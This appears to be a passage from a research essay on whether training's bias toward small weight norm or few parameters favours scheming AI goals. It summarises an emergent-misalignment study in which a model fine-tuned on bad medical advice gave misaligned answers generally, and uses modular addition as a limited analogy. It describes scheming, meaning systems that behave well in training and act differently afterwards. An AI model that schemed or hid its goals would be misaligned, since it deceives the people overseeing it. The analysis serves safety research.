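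Weight norm appears in work on emergent misalignment, where a language model trained on harmful examples from one field starts to behave badly in others. In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice. It gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They also trained a model with a penalty on changes to its behaviour outside medicine. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

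They then rescaled the weights that each kind of training had added and compared the loss on the medical examples at different norms. The general solution reached a lower loss with a smaller norm, and random changes to its weights did less damage. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned. A possible explanation, which they had not yet tested, is that the narrow model must first detect whether a question is medical, and any uncertainty about this lowers the probability it assigns to the bad answer, which raises the loss.

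The comparison resembles the one between margins at equal norm, but no theorem supports it. In a talk on the work, Soligo (2025) said that the measures lack a strong theoretical grounding and that the team had not validated them as predictors. The version published in 2026, *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, adds that experts in a pre-registered survey had failed to predict emergent misalignment. The experiments also do not involve scheming, since training rewarded the bad advice and there was no need for concealment.

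| Source | What has to be simple | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | The goal | Program length |
| Carlsmith | The step from knowing a concept to pursuing it | Parameters used |
| Mallen and Shlegeris | A motivation that works in every situation | Parameters used |
| Scherlis and Belrose | The whole network | Probability of drawing similar weights at random |
| Soligo and colleagues | The change made by further training | Weight norm |

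### What modular addition adds

None of the arguments about scheming proves that training favours goals that are simple by the measure the argument uses. For modular addition, there is a proof of which network the L2,3 norm favours, and we can rank the same network by other measures. Program length can't rank networks that give the same answers if only the answers count.

One way to make Carlsmith's measure exact is to count non-zero weights, but this can rank networks in the opposite order to weight norm. A single-frequency network has far fewer non-zero weights than the max-margin network but needs a much larger norm for the same margin. A proof that schemers' goals take fewer parameters would therefore not show that a penalty on weight norm favours schemers. It would not show the opposite either, because different measures can also agree. For example, norm and program length both favour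 adding over memorizing once there is enough training data.

The example also shows that measuring one part of a network by itself can mislead. Adding the missing frequencies makes a list of the network's parts longer but lowers the norm that the whole network requires. How much norm a goal requires could likewise depend on how it works together with the rest of the system.

Description length also doesn't convert to weight norm at a fixed rate. For large p, a random table takes far more bits to describe than the addition table, but storing it takes at most a few times the norm. If a schemer's goal is 50 bits shorter to describe than another goal, the difference in norm could be almost any size, or zero. The theorems that relate the smallest norm to description length assume conditions that ordinary language models do not meet.

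### Where the comparison stops

A network that adds two numbers has no goals, makes no plans and cannot tell whether it is in training. When the training data covers the full addition table, every candidate circuit gives the right answer to every possible input, so the choice between them doesn't affect behaviour. The concern about scheming is that systems which behave the same way in training will act differently afterwards. Training on part of the table is a slightly closer analogy, because a lookup network and a Fourier circuit then differ on unseen pairs. But they differ because only the Fourier circuit can add, whereas a schemer differs from other systems in how it uses abilities they share.

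The proof also relies on conditions that do not hold for large models, such as a single hidden layer, a quadratic activation and a highly symmetric task. The link between training and the largest margin depends on the loss approaching zero. The loss of a model that predicts text cannot do this, because most sentences can continue in several ways.

Carlsmith's main reason for expecting training to save parameters also doesn't apply to modular addition, because a network with a single task has no other use for them. The result therefore gives no reason to think scheming more or less likely. A closer test would need a system that could learn either of two goals from the same training, like the agent that ran to the right instead of collecting the coin. One could then compare the weight norm and the number of parameters that each goal requires at equal reward, and see which measure predicts what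 the agent learns.
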